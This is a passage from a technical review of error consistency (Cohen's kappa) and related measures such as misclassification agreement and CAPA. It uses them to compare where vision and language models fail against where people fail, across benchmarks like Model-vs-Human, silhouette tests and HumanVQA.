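These limits can be severe in experiments. On the original shape-texture conflict images, where Geirhos and colleagues count the shape category as correct, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18%. Those accuracies alone limit κ to at most about 0.12.

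κ also collapses when one observer is perfect. If a model gets every item right and a person gets 80%, they agree on exactly the items the person gets right, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2, also 0.80, and κ is 0 whatever the person's accuracy or pattern of errors. The same happens if one observer is always wrong. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ has no value.

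κ is only slightly more informative for a nearly perfect model. Suppose the model makes one error in 100 items and the person again gets 80 right. κ is 0.08 if the person also missed that item and −0.02 if not. Both values are close to zero, although in one case the person shared the model's only error. κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies, but a low value may still result from unequal or extreme accuracy.

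### κ as a rate of copying

A κ of 0.27 is hard to interpret in everyday terms. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers an interpretation in which one observer copies the other's response on each item with probability c and otherwise responds independently.

Suppose the second observer copies a fraction c of the first one's responses and answers the remaining items independently. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals c. They always agree on the copied items and agree on the rest at the chance rate c_exp, so their total agreement is c + (1 − c)c_exp. Subtracting c_exp leaves c(1 − c_exp), and dividing by 1 − c_exp gives c. A κ of 0.4 between equally accurate observers therefore matches the agreement expected if the second copied 40% of the first one's responses. Items that are hard for both observers could produce the same κ without any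 copying.

With unequal accuracies, a mismatch factor f enters:

κ = c · f, where f = 2p(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Here p is the accuracy of the observer being copied, and q is the copier's accuracy. If the model in the example copies the person, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, so f is 0.73 and the copying rate is 0.27/0.73, or 37.5%.

The table gives the same figure directly. The model is right on 54 of the 80 items the person gets right (67.5%) and on 6 of the 20 the person gets wrong (30%), a difference of 37.5 percentage points. Under the copy model, this difference always equals c, because the person's success affects the model's only through copying.

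The copying rate depends on who copies whom. If the person copies the model, the rate for the same data is 25%, the difference between the person's accuracy on the model's 60 successes (54 right, or 90%) and on its 40 failures (26 right, or 65%). κ is 0.27 in both directions. Anyone who reports a copying rate therefore has to state which observer is treated as copying the other.

### How many items are enough?

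κ depends on a small number of informative items, so it is a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by *bootstrapping*. They draw N items at random from the N in the experiment, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each item brings both observers' results with it. They recalculate κ, repeat the procedure many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. For the 100-item example, the interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.45.

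When a benchmark averages κ over several people and several kinds of image, the whole calculation is repeated on each resample to give a confidence interval for the final average. As described, the procedure resamples items but keeps the participants fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about whether another group of people would have given similar answers.

The copy model is useful before an experiment too. Researchers can choose the accuracies and the κ they expect, simulate both observers, and see how much the estimates vary. With a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues find that the interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and models that earlier work had reported. A standard large-sample approximation gives similar widths:

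| Trials | Both observers 50% accurate | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The width of the confidence interval for κ falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. High accuracy widens the interval because there are fewer errors to compare. When accuracy is near either extreme, estimates from small samples are also too low on average. In some of these samples, one observer makes no errors, which gives a κ of zero.

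Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. Completing that many trials is demanding for a person, though not for a model.

To test only whether κ differs from zero, both groups simulate independent observers with suitable accuracies and check how often they produce a κ as large as the measured one. For two independent, equally accurate observers and 160 trials, κ falls between about −0.15 and 0.15 by chance alone in 95% of experiments. With 1,280 trials, the range shrinks to about ±0.05. Geirhos and colleagues warn against Cohen's original formula for the interval, which many publications still use even though later statisticians showed it was wrong.

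### Three quarters right, or half?

Klein and colleagues also recommend that researchers comparing several models with people choose items on which people are right half the time, which is in tension with the 75% target. If p is 0.5, the mismatch factor f equals 1 whatever the model's accuracy q, so κ equals the copying rate.

At 75% human accuracy, κ also depends on the model's accuracy. If three models each copy 30% of a person's responses and have overall accuracies of 50%, 75% and 90%, their κ values are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.38. A ranking by κ would put the most accurate model first even though all three copy equally often.

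The reasons for choosing 75% accuracy are mostly practical. Psychologists aim for about this level because people lose motivation when they fail too often, while very easy items produce too few errors. The interval is slightly narrower at 50%, as the table of widths shows. But images hard enough for people to fail half the time may be so distorted that many answers are guesses, and guesses have no pattern for a model to match.

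κ is also capped when the person is right only half the time. A model with 90% accuracy can't copy 30% of that person's responses, because about half of the copies would be wrong, giving it an error rate of at least 15% instead of 10%. It can copy at most 20%, so its κ can't exceed 0.2.

Researchers who prefer the easier items can still calculate f from the two accuracies, divide κ by f to get the copying rate, and report both κ and the copying rate. This corrects for the mismatch if the copy model's assumptions hold, but it can't recover information about errors that an accurate model never made.

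### One person or a group?

Experiments usually involve several people, and there are two ways to compare a model with them. Researchers can calculate κ against each person and average the results, or compare the model with the group as a whole. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, shows how closely the two are related by rewriting the formula as

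κ = 2 Cov(m, h) / (1 − c_exp)

For each item, m is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h is the share of people who are right. The covariance of m and h is positive when the model tends to succeed on items that more people get right. With one person, h is also 0 or 1, and the covariance in the example is 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.06. Doubling that and dividing by 0.44 gives 0.27 again.

The two methods use the same observed agreement and differ only in how they correct for chance. Across 45 models and ten people, whose accuracies ranged from 59% to 84%, their results never differed by more than 0.013.

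The usual reference value, the *human-human ceiling*, is the average κ over all pairs of people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the 45 pairs averaged 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. With this much variation, a model can exceed the average, so it is not a strict upper limit. A model compared with a group's pooled responses may also have an easier target than a person compared with another person, because pooled responses are less erratic than one person's.

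*HumanVQA* compares models with the participants' consensus, so it also compares each participant with the remaining participants. This human-to-human κ was 0.63 in one viewing condition and 0.37 in another. A model with a κ of 0.35 would be close to the human value in the second condition but far below it in the first.

### The same item, but a different wrong answer

κ is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong, so it treats all joint errors alike. If one observer calls a bear a cat and another calls it a book, this counts as agreement. Two models that got every item wrong in different ways would have an observed agreement of 100%, although κ would be undefined.

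Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, therefore propose *misclassification agreement*. They keep only the items that both observers got wrong and apply Cohen's kappa to the wrong answers themselves:

MA = (a_obs − a_exp) / (1 − a_exp)

Here a_obs is the share of joint errors on which both observers gave the same wrong answer. Each observer chose a given category on some share of the joint errors, and a_exp is the product of those two shares, summed over all categories.

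The person and the model in the example share 14 errors. Suppose they give the same wrong answer on eight of them, and both use the same seven categories twice each. Then a_obs is 8/14, or 0.57, a_exp is 7 × (1/7)², or 0.14, and misclassification agreement is 0.5. If they had given different wrong answers on all 14, misclassification agreement would be negative, but κ would still be 0.27.

Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers that scored high on one measure and low on the other. Pairs with high κ but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted images, on which both observers did badly. When κ was low but misclassification agreement was high, both observers were mostly accurate, so there were few joint errors to compare. The fourteen joint errors in the example are far too few for a reliable score.

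The correction for chance also works poorly when there are few categories. With only two, observers who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure is uninformative. With three equally common categories, two observers who are both wrong and choose at random between the wrong categories will match half the time. The formula sets chance agreement at a third, so they score 0.25 even though they match only by chance.

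Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used both measures to compare people with one another on distorted photographs. Under moderate distortion, noise and blur produced similar κ, but noise led people to the same wrong answer much more often than blur did. When contrast was severely reduced, people still agreed closely on which images were hard but rarely gave the same wrong answer. When images became unrecognisable, both kinds of agreement broke down. The paper excludes those images from its comparison of models with people because they produce no consistent human pattern for a model to match.

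### Comparing confusion matrices

A *confusion matrix* is a table of how often an observer gives each answer for each true category. Comparing two observers' matrices shows whether they make the same kinds of mistake, such as calling cars trucks, without matching their answers item by item.

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, turn each observer's errors into a probability distribution and calculate the *Jensen-Shannon distance* between them:

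JS(P, Q) = √( [D(P‖M) + D(Q‖M)] / 2 )

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P_i log(P_i/M_i) over all types of error. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical. The class-wise version of the distance groups errors only by true category, so 16 categories give 16 shares. The inter-class version also groups them by the wrong answer given, which makes 16 × 15, or 240, types of error.

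On images with conflicting shape and texture, the class-wise distance closely followed κ, but the inter-class distance showed no correlation with it. Vision transformers were closer to people than a ResNet by κ, but further away by the inter-class distance. With only four transformers and one ResNet, this is weak evidence about the architectures, but it shows that the choice of measure can change which model appears closer to people. Estimating how often each of the 240 error types occurs also takes a lot of data. A person with 78% accuracy on 1,280 images makes about 280 errors, little more than one per type on average.

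Xu and colleagues propose a related score, class-level error similarity. For each true category, they calculate a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two observers' wrong answers, weight it by the number of errors, and add up the results. If the total is d, the similarity is 1/(1 + d). The observers need not have seen the same images, so researchers can apply the score to old experiments for which only the confusion matrices survive.

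However, the distance between two confusion matrices doesn't show whether the observers fail on the same images. Suppose two observers see the same 50 cats and each calls ten of them dogs, with no overlap between the two sets of ten. Their confusion matrices are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but κ is −0.25 because they never misclassify the same cat.

### A version for language models

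Multiple-choice questions are a simple case in which two models can both be wrong but give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the questions that two models both get wrong and measures how often they choose the same option. With three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. κ would have been the same if those models had spread their answers over all the wrong options.

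Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in one measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). It has the same form as κ but compares the options chosen, and it can use the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the average over questions of

Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. This is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

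p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The division by k − 1 reflects the assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If each model simply picks one of two options, CAPA equals κ.

Suppose the 100 items in the earlier example are questions with four options, and each observer picks one option per question. Chance agreement for CAPA is then 0.48 + 0.08/3, or 0.507. CAPA is 0.35 if the observers choose the same wrong option on all 14 questions they both miss, and 0.07 if they do so on none of them, while κ is 0.27 in both cases.

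Goel and colleagues show why probabilities matter with an example of two questions, each with options A and B. One model gives A a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. The correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second. Both models choose A each time, so both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, and κ is 1. Their observed probabilistic agreement is only 0.61, and 0.505 is expected by chance, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

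Whether 0.21 is the better figure depends on what one wants to measure. CAPA treats uncertainty as a source of disagreement, even when a model is compared with itself. If a model assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every two-option question, comparing it with an exact copy gives observed and chance agreement of 0.52 each, so CAPA is 0. CAPA approaches 1 only when the two models are both similar and confident.

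The assumption about wrong options also matters because some questions have one tempting wrong answer, which observers who reason quite differently may all choose. CAPA counts this as similarity between the models, even though the question may be the cause. Collecting people's answers to the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. A person normally gives one answer and no probabilities, so the comparison would have to use the version of CAPA based on chosen options.

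## Do models and people now fail on the same items?

In 2020, models and people mostly did not fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues compared people's answers from the 2018 shape and texture experiments with those of sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, where only the shape category counts as correct, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

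On edge drawings, too, κ between networks and people was close to zero. ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in κ on either set. On silhouettes it explained about a quarter, and κ was higher for more accurate networks. On ordinary photographs κ was lower for more accurate networks, but that comparison involved only two people and images that nearly everyone gets right, so there were few errors to compare.

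### A brain-inspired network that behaved like ResNet-50

CORnet-S, one of the networks in the study, had a brain-inspired design with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models partly by how well their internal activity predicts neuron firing in primates viewing the same images. Its developers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the part of the brain that recognises objects.

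On the conflict images, CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people, slightly below ResNet-50 and below AlexNet, a 2012 network, at 0.080. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest κ between any two people. But CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so they got largely the same images right despite their different designs. The highest κ between any two networks was 0.793, on edge drawings, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect.

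Part of the gap between networks and people comes from accuracy. ResNet-50 got far fewer of the conflict images right than people did, which limits κ to about 0.12, so its κ of 0.068 with people is more than half the possible maximum. Converting κ to a copying rate corrects for this limit. ResNet-50's agreement with people then corresponds to copying about 13% of a person's responses, compared with roughly 33% between two people. People still agreed more with each other, but by a factor of about two and a half instead of five.

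### Fifty-two models and seventeen sets of images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) extended the comparison to a wider range of images with a benchmark called Model-vs-Human. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets use distortions such as noise or reduced contrast, usually at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, stylised images, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy but still agreed less with people than people did with one another. This gap was narrowing on some sets for models trained on very large datasets.

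Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to the scores of the benchmark's 52 models. The gap between models and people remained clear, but most differences between models did not. When they ranked the models by κ, each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broad order was fairly stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order. A version of CLIP came first, partly because it did much better on sketches and stylised images.

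They also found that a model and a person often had very different accuracies, while two people usually had similar ones. This limits κ more for model-person pairs than for pairs of people, so some of the gap comes from how many errors the models make rather than which items they fail on.

Brain-Score uses the same human data and divides each human-model κ by the κ between people. It doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated those answers from the published κ values and plausible accuracies. CLIP again came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second, so a developer who chose between those models by rank would be relying largely on noise.

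Li and colleagues report κ values from 0 to 0.4 between models and people on LAION-C, the set of artificial distortions designed to be rare on the web. This is about the same range as in the 2021 results for older models on older images. They conclude that models had become more robust without becoming more human-like. But their 19 participants averaged only 600 trials each, far fewer than the recommended 1,000, and the κ values have no confidence intervals.

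### Blurring the image first

Image generators seemed to be an exception. Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, and its κ of 0.31 with people on Model-vs-Human was higher than that of any earlier model. One explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks every test image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, while most other models in the benchmark use 224 by 224. Shrinking acts as a *low-pass filter*, which keeps broad patterns of light and dark and weakens fine detail.

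They applied such filters to the input of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, without changing the model's weights. In one test they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they blurred it, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
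| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Shrinking the images was enough to give OpenCLIP a higher κ than Imagen and most of Imagen's shape bias, so a model doesn't need to generate images to get scores like these. Imagen's training may still contribute to its scores, since the experiments changed OpenCLIP's input and not Imagen's. Filtering also raised shape bias and κ for almost all the models that Wolff and colleagues tried, and an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with no extra training. Beyond a certain amount of blur, κ fell while shape bias kept rising.

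Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's average accuracy to the human level, which can itself raise κ. But even before blurring, the average accuracies of 78% for OpenCLIP and 72% for humans would have allowed a κ of up to 0.84, far above the original 0.28. This limit is rough because the benchmark calculates κ separately for each condition, and accuracies may differ more within a condition than on average.

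For the last row of the table, Wolff and colleagues used training to find how much of each frequency to keep so that the model's right and wrong answers matched people's as closely as possible. The resulting filter was again mostly low-pass. Its κ of 0.38 is probably too high, because the same images were used for training and testing. The amount of blur was also chosen by trying several strengths on the benchmark.

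A filter based on separate measurements of human vision avoids this problem. How much contrast people need to see a pattern of stripes depends on the width of the stripes and how long they appear. At the benchmark's 200-millisecond viewing time, people are relatively insensitive to fine stripes. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from 1979 measurements of this sensitivity, which gave a κ of 0.365, almost as high as the best blur. Part of the earlier disagreement may therefore have arisen because the models could use fine detail that people barely saw when shown the images so briefly. People become more sensitive to fine detail when they look for longer, so the same blur might no longer help.

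A model's κ with people could exceed 0.43, the average between people. Wolff and colleagues calculated the set of right and wrong answers that would best match the participants' and found a maximum κ of 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%.

### Between classifying and generating

The filtering results don't settle whether training a model to generate images makes it more human-like, because Imagen and OpenCLIP also differ in design and training data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* isolates the training objective by training eleven versions of the same network. The network assigns a joint probability to an image x and a label y, whose logarithm has two parts:

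log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part rewards correct classification, and the second rewards giving high probability to real images. Training maximises the average over the training data of

(1 − α) log p(y | x) + α r log p(x)

where r keeps the two parts at a comparable scale. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images.

Agreement with people on distorted images was highest at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. The best α was also between the extremes in the study's five other comparisons with people. It was lowest (0.3) for a test of which parts of an image the network relies on, and highest (0.8) for a test of how well its uncertainty matches people's.

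The uncertainty test uses small photographs that many people have labelled. The score is the cross-entropy −Σ h(y) log p(y | x), where h(y) is the share of people who choose label y and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that label. Lower is better. Suppose 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog. A model that gives those same probabilities scores 0.61, while one that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% scores 1.39, even if the animal is a cat. Unlike κ, this measure penalises a model for being confident where people disagree.

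The α = 1 network did poorly, but it never learned to classify, so it could hardly match people's pattern of correct classifications. The paper excludes it from one analysis of shape bias for this reason. Comparing α = 0 with the mixed versions is more informative, and adding a generative component raised κ in that comparison. The mixed networks still had a lower κ than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which trained on far more data. Together with the filtering study, this suggests that generative training can help but a model can reach a higher κ without it.

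The paper gives the κ between people as about 0.39, while Wolff and colleagues give 0.43. Blurred OpenCLIP has a κ of 0.37, which is almost level with people if 0.39 is the right comparison and clearly below them if 0.43 is.

### Distortions matched for difficulty

An average over all distortions can hide differences between models, because the mildest versions barely affect people and the strongest make objects unrecognisable. The settings of different distortions aren't comparable either, as a blur of strength 5 has no natural equivalent in noise. Xu and colleagues therefore graded the Model-vs-Human distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy:

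Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are people's average log-odds of a correct answer on the distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation among people on the undistorted images. For example, if the log-odds fall from 2.9 (about 95% accuracy) to 1.1 (75%) and s_u is 0.6, Δ is −3.

A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on undistorted images. The second and third had moderate and severe distortions, and in the fourth people performed at chance. Difficulty explained people's pattern of mistakes much better than the type of distortion did. For instance, people's mistakes could be more similar between moderate blur and moderate noise than between moderate and severe blur.

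Xu and colleagues then scored each model by dividing its agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. The score averages κ and misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong answers themselves. The ranking of models changed with the severity of distortion, so a single average across severities would have hidden the change. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks and models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, agreed with people more than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, the convolutional networks agreed with people less than both other groups did, and their κ was close to zero for strong blur and strong noise.

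No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, and the models trained on image-text pairs were the most consistent across both levels. The comparison between architectures is less certain because the groups differ in training data as well as design, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Each condition also had only four participants.

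### Eighty silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* provides the strongest evidence that some models now fail on the same items as people. It tests 45 models, including many commercial ones that can answer questions about images, on 80 of the silhouettes from 2018. The human participants averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 of the models scored higher. Four of those 34 also had a κ with people at or above the human-human ceiling of 0.489. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that ceiling.

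| Observer | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 69–85% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 69–86% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 66–85% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 77–92% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 66–84% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 75–91% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 72–89% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 64–82% | 0.315 |

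These figures are imprecise because they come from only 80 images. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have an accuracy interval entirely above the human average. They include just one of the four models that reached the ceiling, GPT-5.4 Pro. The intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty of comparisons between models, since all the models saw the same images.

κ is less precise still. For two individual observers who are each right about 75% of the time, a 95% interval based on 80 images would be about 0.44 wide. Comparing each model with ten people at once should narrow it, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still includes the ceiling. With 45 models, a few would also be likely to score above their true value by chance. The results therefore support the claim that the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on these images, but not that they agree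 better.

The range among people supports the same interpretation. When the study compared each participant with the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. About three quarters of the models scored within that range, including the highest-scoring model, at 0.589.

Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had κ values of 0.329 and 0.389, both well below Opus 4.6, although all three had similar accuracy. Agreement on silhouettes also did not carry over to other tasks. When asked to pick the odd one out of three objects, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice as people 40.4% of the time, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always naming the same position. GPT-5.5 matched people's choices 56.2% of the time.

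The new study's scores for older image classifiers aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on the silhouettes in the new study, while the sixteen convolutional networks tested in 2020 averaged 54%. The new study built a reference pattern for each category from ResNet-50's internal features on the other 80 silhouettes, then assigned each test image to the closest pattern instead of using the network's ordinary ImageNet answers. This helps a network use shape information that its ordinary answers may not reflect.

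### Questions about pictures

Naming a silhouette is a simple task. *HumanVQA*, released in November 2026, compares people and 20 models on 960 questions about images, such as where one object is in relation to another. Each question had two possible answers. In all, 153 people took part, and they saw the images under four conditions:

| Condition | Image shown for | Question first shown | Accuracy | κ between one person and the rest |
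|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the image | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the image | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | as long as wanted | after the image | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | as long as wanted | before the image | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Thirteen models were more accurate than people who only glimpsed the image, but only six were more accurate than people who did a guided search. The highest error consistency (κ) between a model and people was about 0.4. That is similar to the κ between people who glimpsed the image, but well below the 0.63 between people in guided search, the condition most like the models' task.

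CLIP and five similar models process the image and the text separately, then measure how well they match. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds. The other fourteen models read the image and question together and generate an answer. Eight of them had errors closest to those of people in guided search, three to those of people in free viewing, and the three least accurate to those of people who had only a glimpse.

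Accuracy could explain much of this pattern, because every model in the first group was less accurate than every model in the second. To test this, the study shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found similarly difficult. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy and its general sensitivity to difficulty but removes any finer match with people's errors. The first group resembled the glimpse condition about as much as its shuffled answers did. But nine of the fourteen models in the second group, including all the strongest, resembled guided search more than their shuffled answers did. Which condition a given model matches best is uncertain, since between four and eleven of the fourteen were closest to guided search, depending on the statistic and the treatment of ties.

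Some of the disagreement comes from limits on what people could see. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people in guided search got wrong. For the eleven strongest models of the second group, 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that make up 30% of the test and often ask about small details in large pictures. People viewed the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Strong models rarely shared a failure on something people find easy. People answered 518 questions correctly in guided search, and at least nine of the eleven strongest models failed together on only two of them.

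Asking models to imitate people didn't make their errors more like people's. Twelve models had to predict what a person would answer in a given condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. They changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but their predictions matched people in that condition no better than their ordinary answers did. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people.

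Many of the models in the silhouette and question studies are built on language models, but both studies test them on images. In one text-only check, *HumanVQA* gave the models the questions without the pictures. Their accuracy fell to between 49% and 60% (guessing would give 50%), and their errors no longer resembled those of people in any particular condition. CAPA compares language models with one another, so a high score does not show that they fail on the same questions as people.

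### How much has changed since 2020?

Comparing the 0.068 from 2020 with the 0.589 from 2026 would be misleading, because the first was measured on cue-conflict images and the second on silhouettes, where networks already agreed better with people in 2020. Model-vs-Human allows a fairer comparison because its images and human answers have not changed since 2021, when the gap in κ between models and people was about 0.2. The gap is now 0.15 for OpenCLIP on the original images and 0.06 when the images are blurred. Blurring the images, without changing the model, accounts for more than half of the drop from 0.2 to 0.06.

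Accuracy has improved more clearly, and this may soon make κ harder to interpret. People get 72% of the Model-vs-Human images right. A model with 95% accuracy could have a κ of at most about 0.24 with a person of average accuracy, which is lower than OpenCLIP's current κ on the original images. If models keep improving on these images, their κ with people must eventually fall, even if people also make every error the models still make.

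## What does agreement with people prove about shortcuts?

It is tempting to treat a low κ between a model and people as a sign that the model relies on a shortcut. The argument runs as follows:

1. People use the intended rule.
2. Two observers who use the same rule get the same items wrong.
3. So if a model and people get different items wrong, the model uses a different rule.
4. A rule that differs from the intended one is probably a shortcut.

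The conclusion that the model uses a different rule depends on the two preceding assumptions, and neither is always true. Even if the model uses a different rule, that rule may not be a shortcut, because some rules are better than the one people use.

### People take shortcuts too

In their paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues describe a fictional student who learns a history chapter by rote. He does well on a multiple-choice exam but would struggle with an essay question. They also note that people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, although a missing background reduces people's accuracy much less than a network's.

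Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found stronger effects in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word and two options. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. People chose "colder", the correct answer, 79% of the time. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. The stew was also on the table, so a rule based on the food's location would still give "colder". People seem to have relied on the association between stew and stoves, which is usually reliable but gives the wrong answer here.

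People averaged 71% accuracy on the whole test. Participants in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness doesn't explain all the errors. Some may reflect a reasonable reading of the story, since someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it.

Gemma-4-12b's answers matched people's most closely, but it averaged only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. A developer who selected for agreement with people would have chosen gemma-4-12b, which shared more of people's errors.

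Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models by switching off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether a story mentioned a painting or a mountain. Switching these off reduced agreement with people much more than switching off heads that responded to relevant relations, such as north or south. The resemblance therefore came largely from the models' sensitivity to irrelevant content. The evidence that people reason in the same way is less direct, because nobody can run this experiment on them.

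People are a better reference for naming objects, where they usually follow shape. But *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. To avoid this, evaluators need to measure what people do on the same items and separately check whether people's answers follow the intended rule.

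### The same rule can produce different errors

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between *competence* (what a system knows) and *performance* (what it does when tested) from linguistics and developmental psychology. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Poor control of their hands can hide what they know about falling objects.

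Eyesight and viewing time can also hide a similarity between models and people, as the experiments with blurred images suggest. The response format can make them seem more different than they are. Some networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently called certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", while people describe the same patterns as stripes or noise. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, people picked the network's answer more often than chance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the related point that the extra demands of a task can hide a language model's abilities.

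Some differences between people and models remain in a fairer test. Firestone cites an experiment that altered images to fool networks with a simulated retina. The alterations also led people to mistake a cat for a dog when they saw the image briefly. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, object that people saw these images for only 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two similar categories. Changing each pixel by at most 1% can make a ResNet-50 classify bananas as a crocodile, and they doubt that such a small change could fool a person in this way.

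Firestone's example of a real difference in competence is a test in which nine convolutional networks judged whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, but the networks scored at or near chance, even though people and networks chose between the same two answers. This doesn't show that no network could learn the task because, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, a failure to train particular networks is little evidence about other designs or training data. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks where earlier work had suggested it was.

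Random slips cause a more basic problem for the argument, because two observers who use the same strategy can still have an expected κ of zero. This would happen if two people added up columns of figures by the same correct method and each made a slip on a random 10% of them, since all their errors would be slips. The example contradicts the claim by Geirhos and colleagues, in the paper that introduced error consistency, that a κ of zero implies different strategies.

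If the rule itself also fails on some items, κ will be above zero but can be far below 1. Suppose the rule fails on 20 of 100 images, and each observer also misses a random 10% of the other 80 through inattention. The expected κ is about 0.64, and it falls to 0.44 if they miss 20% of the other 80. A shared rule therefore guarantees consistent errors only when the rule, rather than random slips, causes most of the errors.

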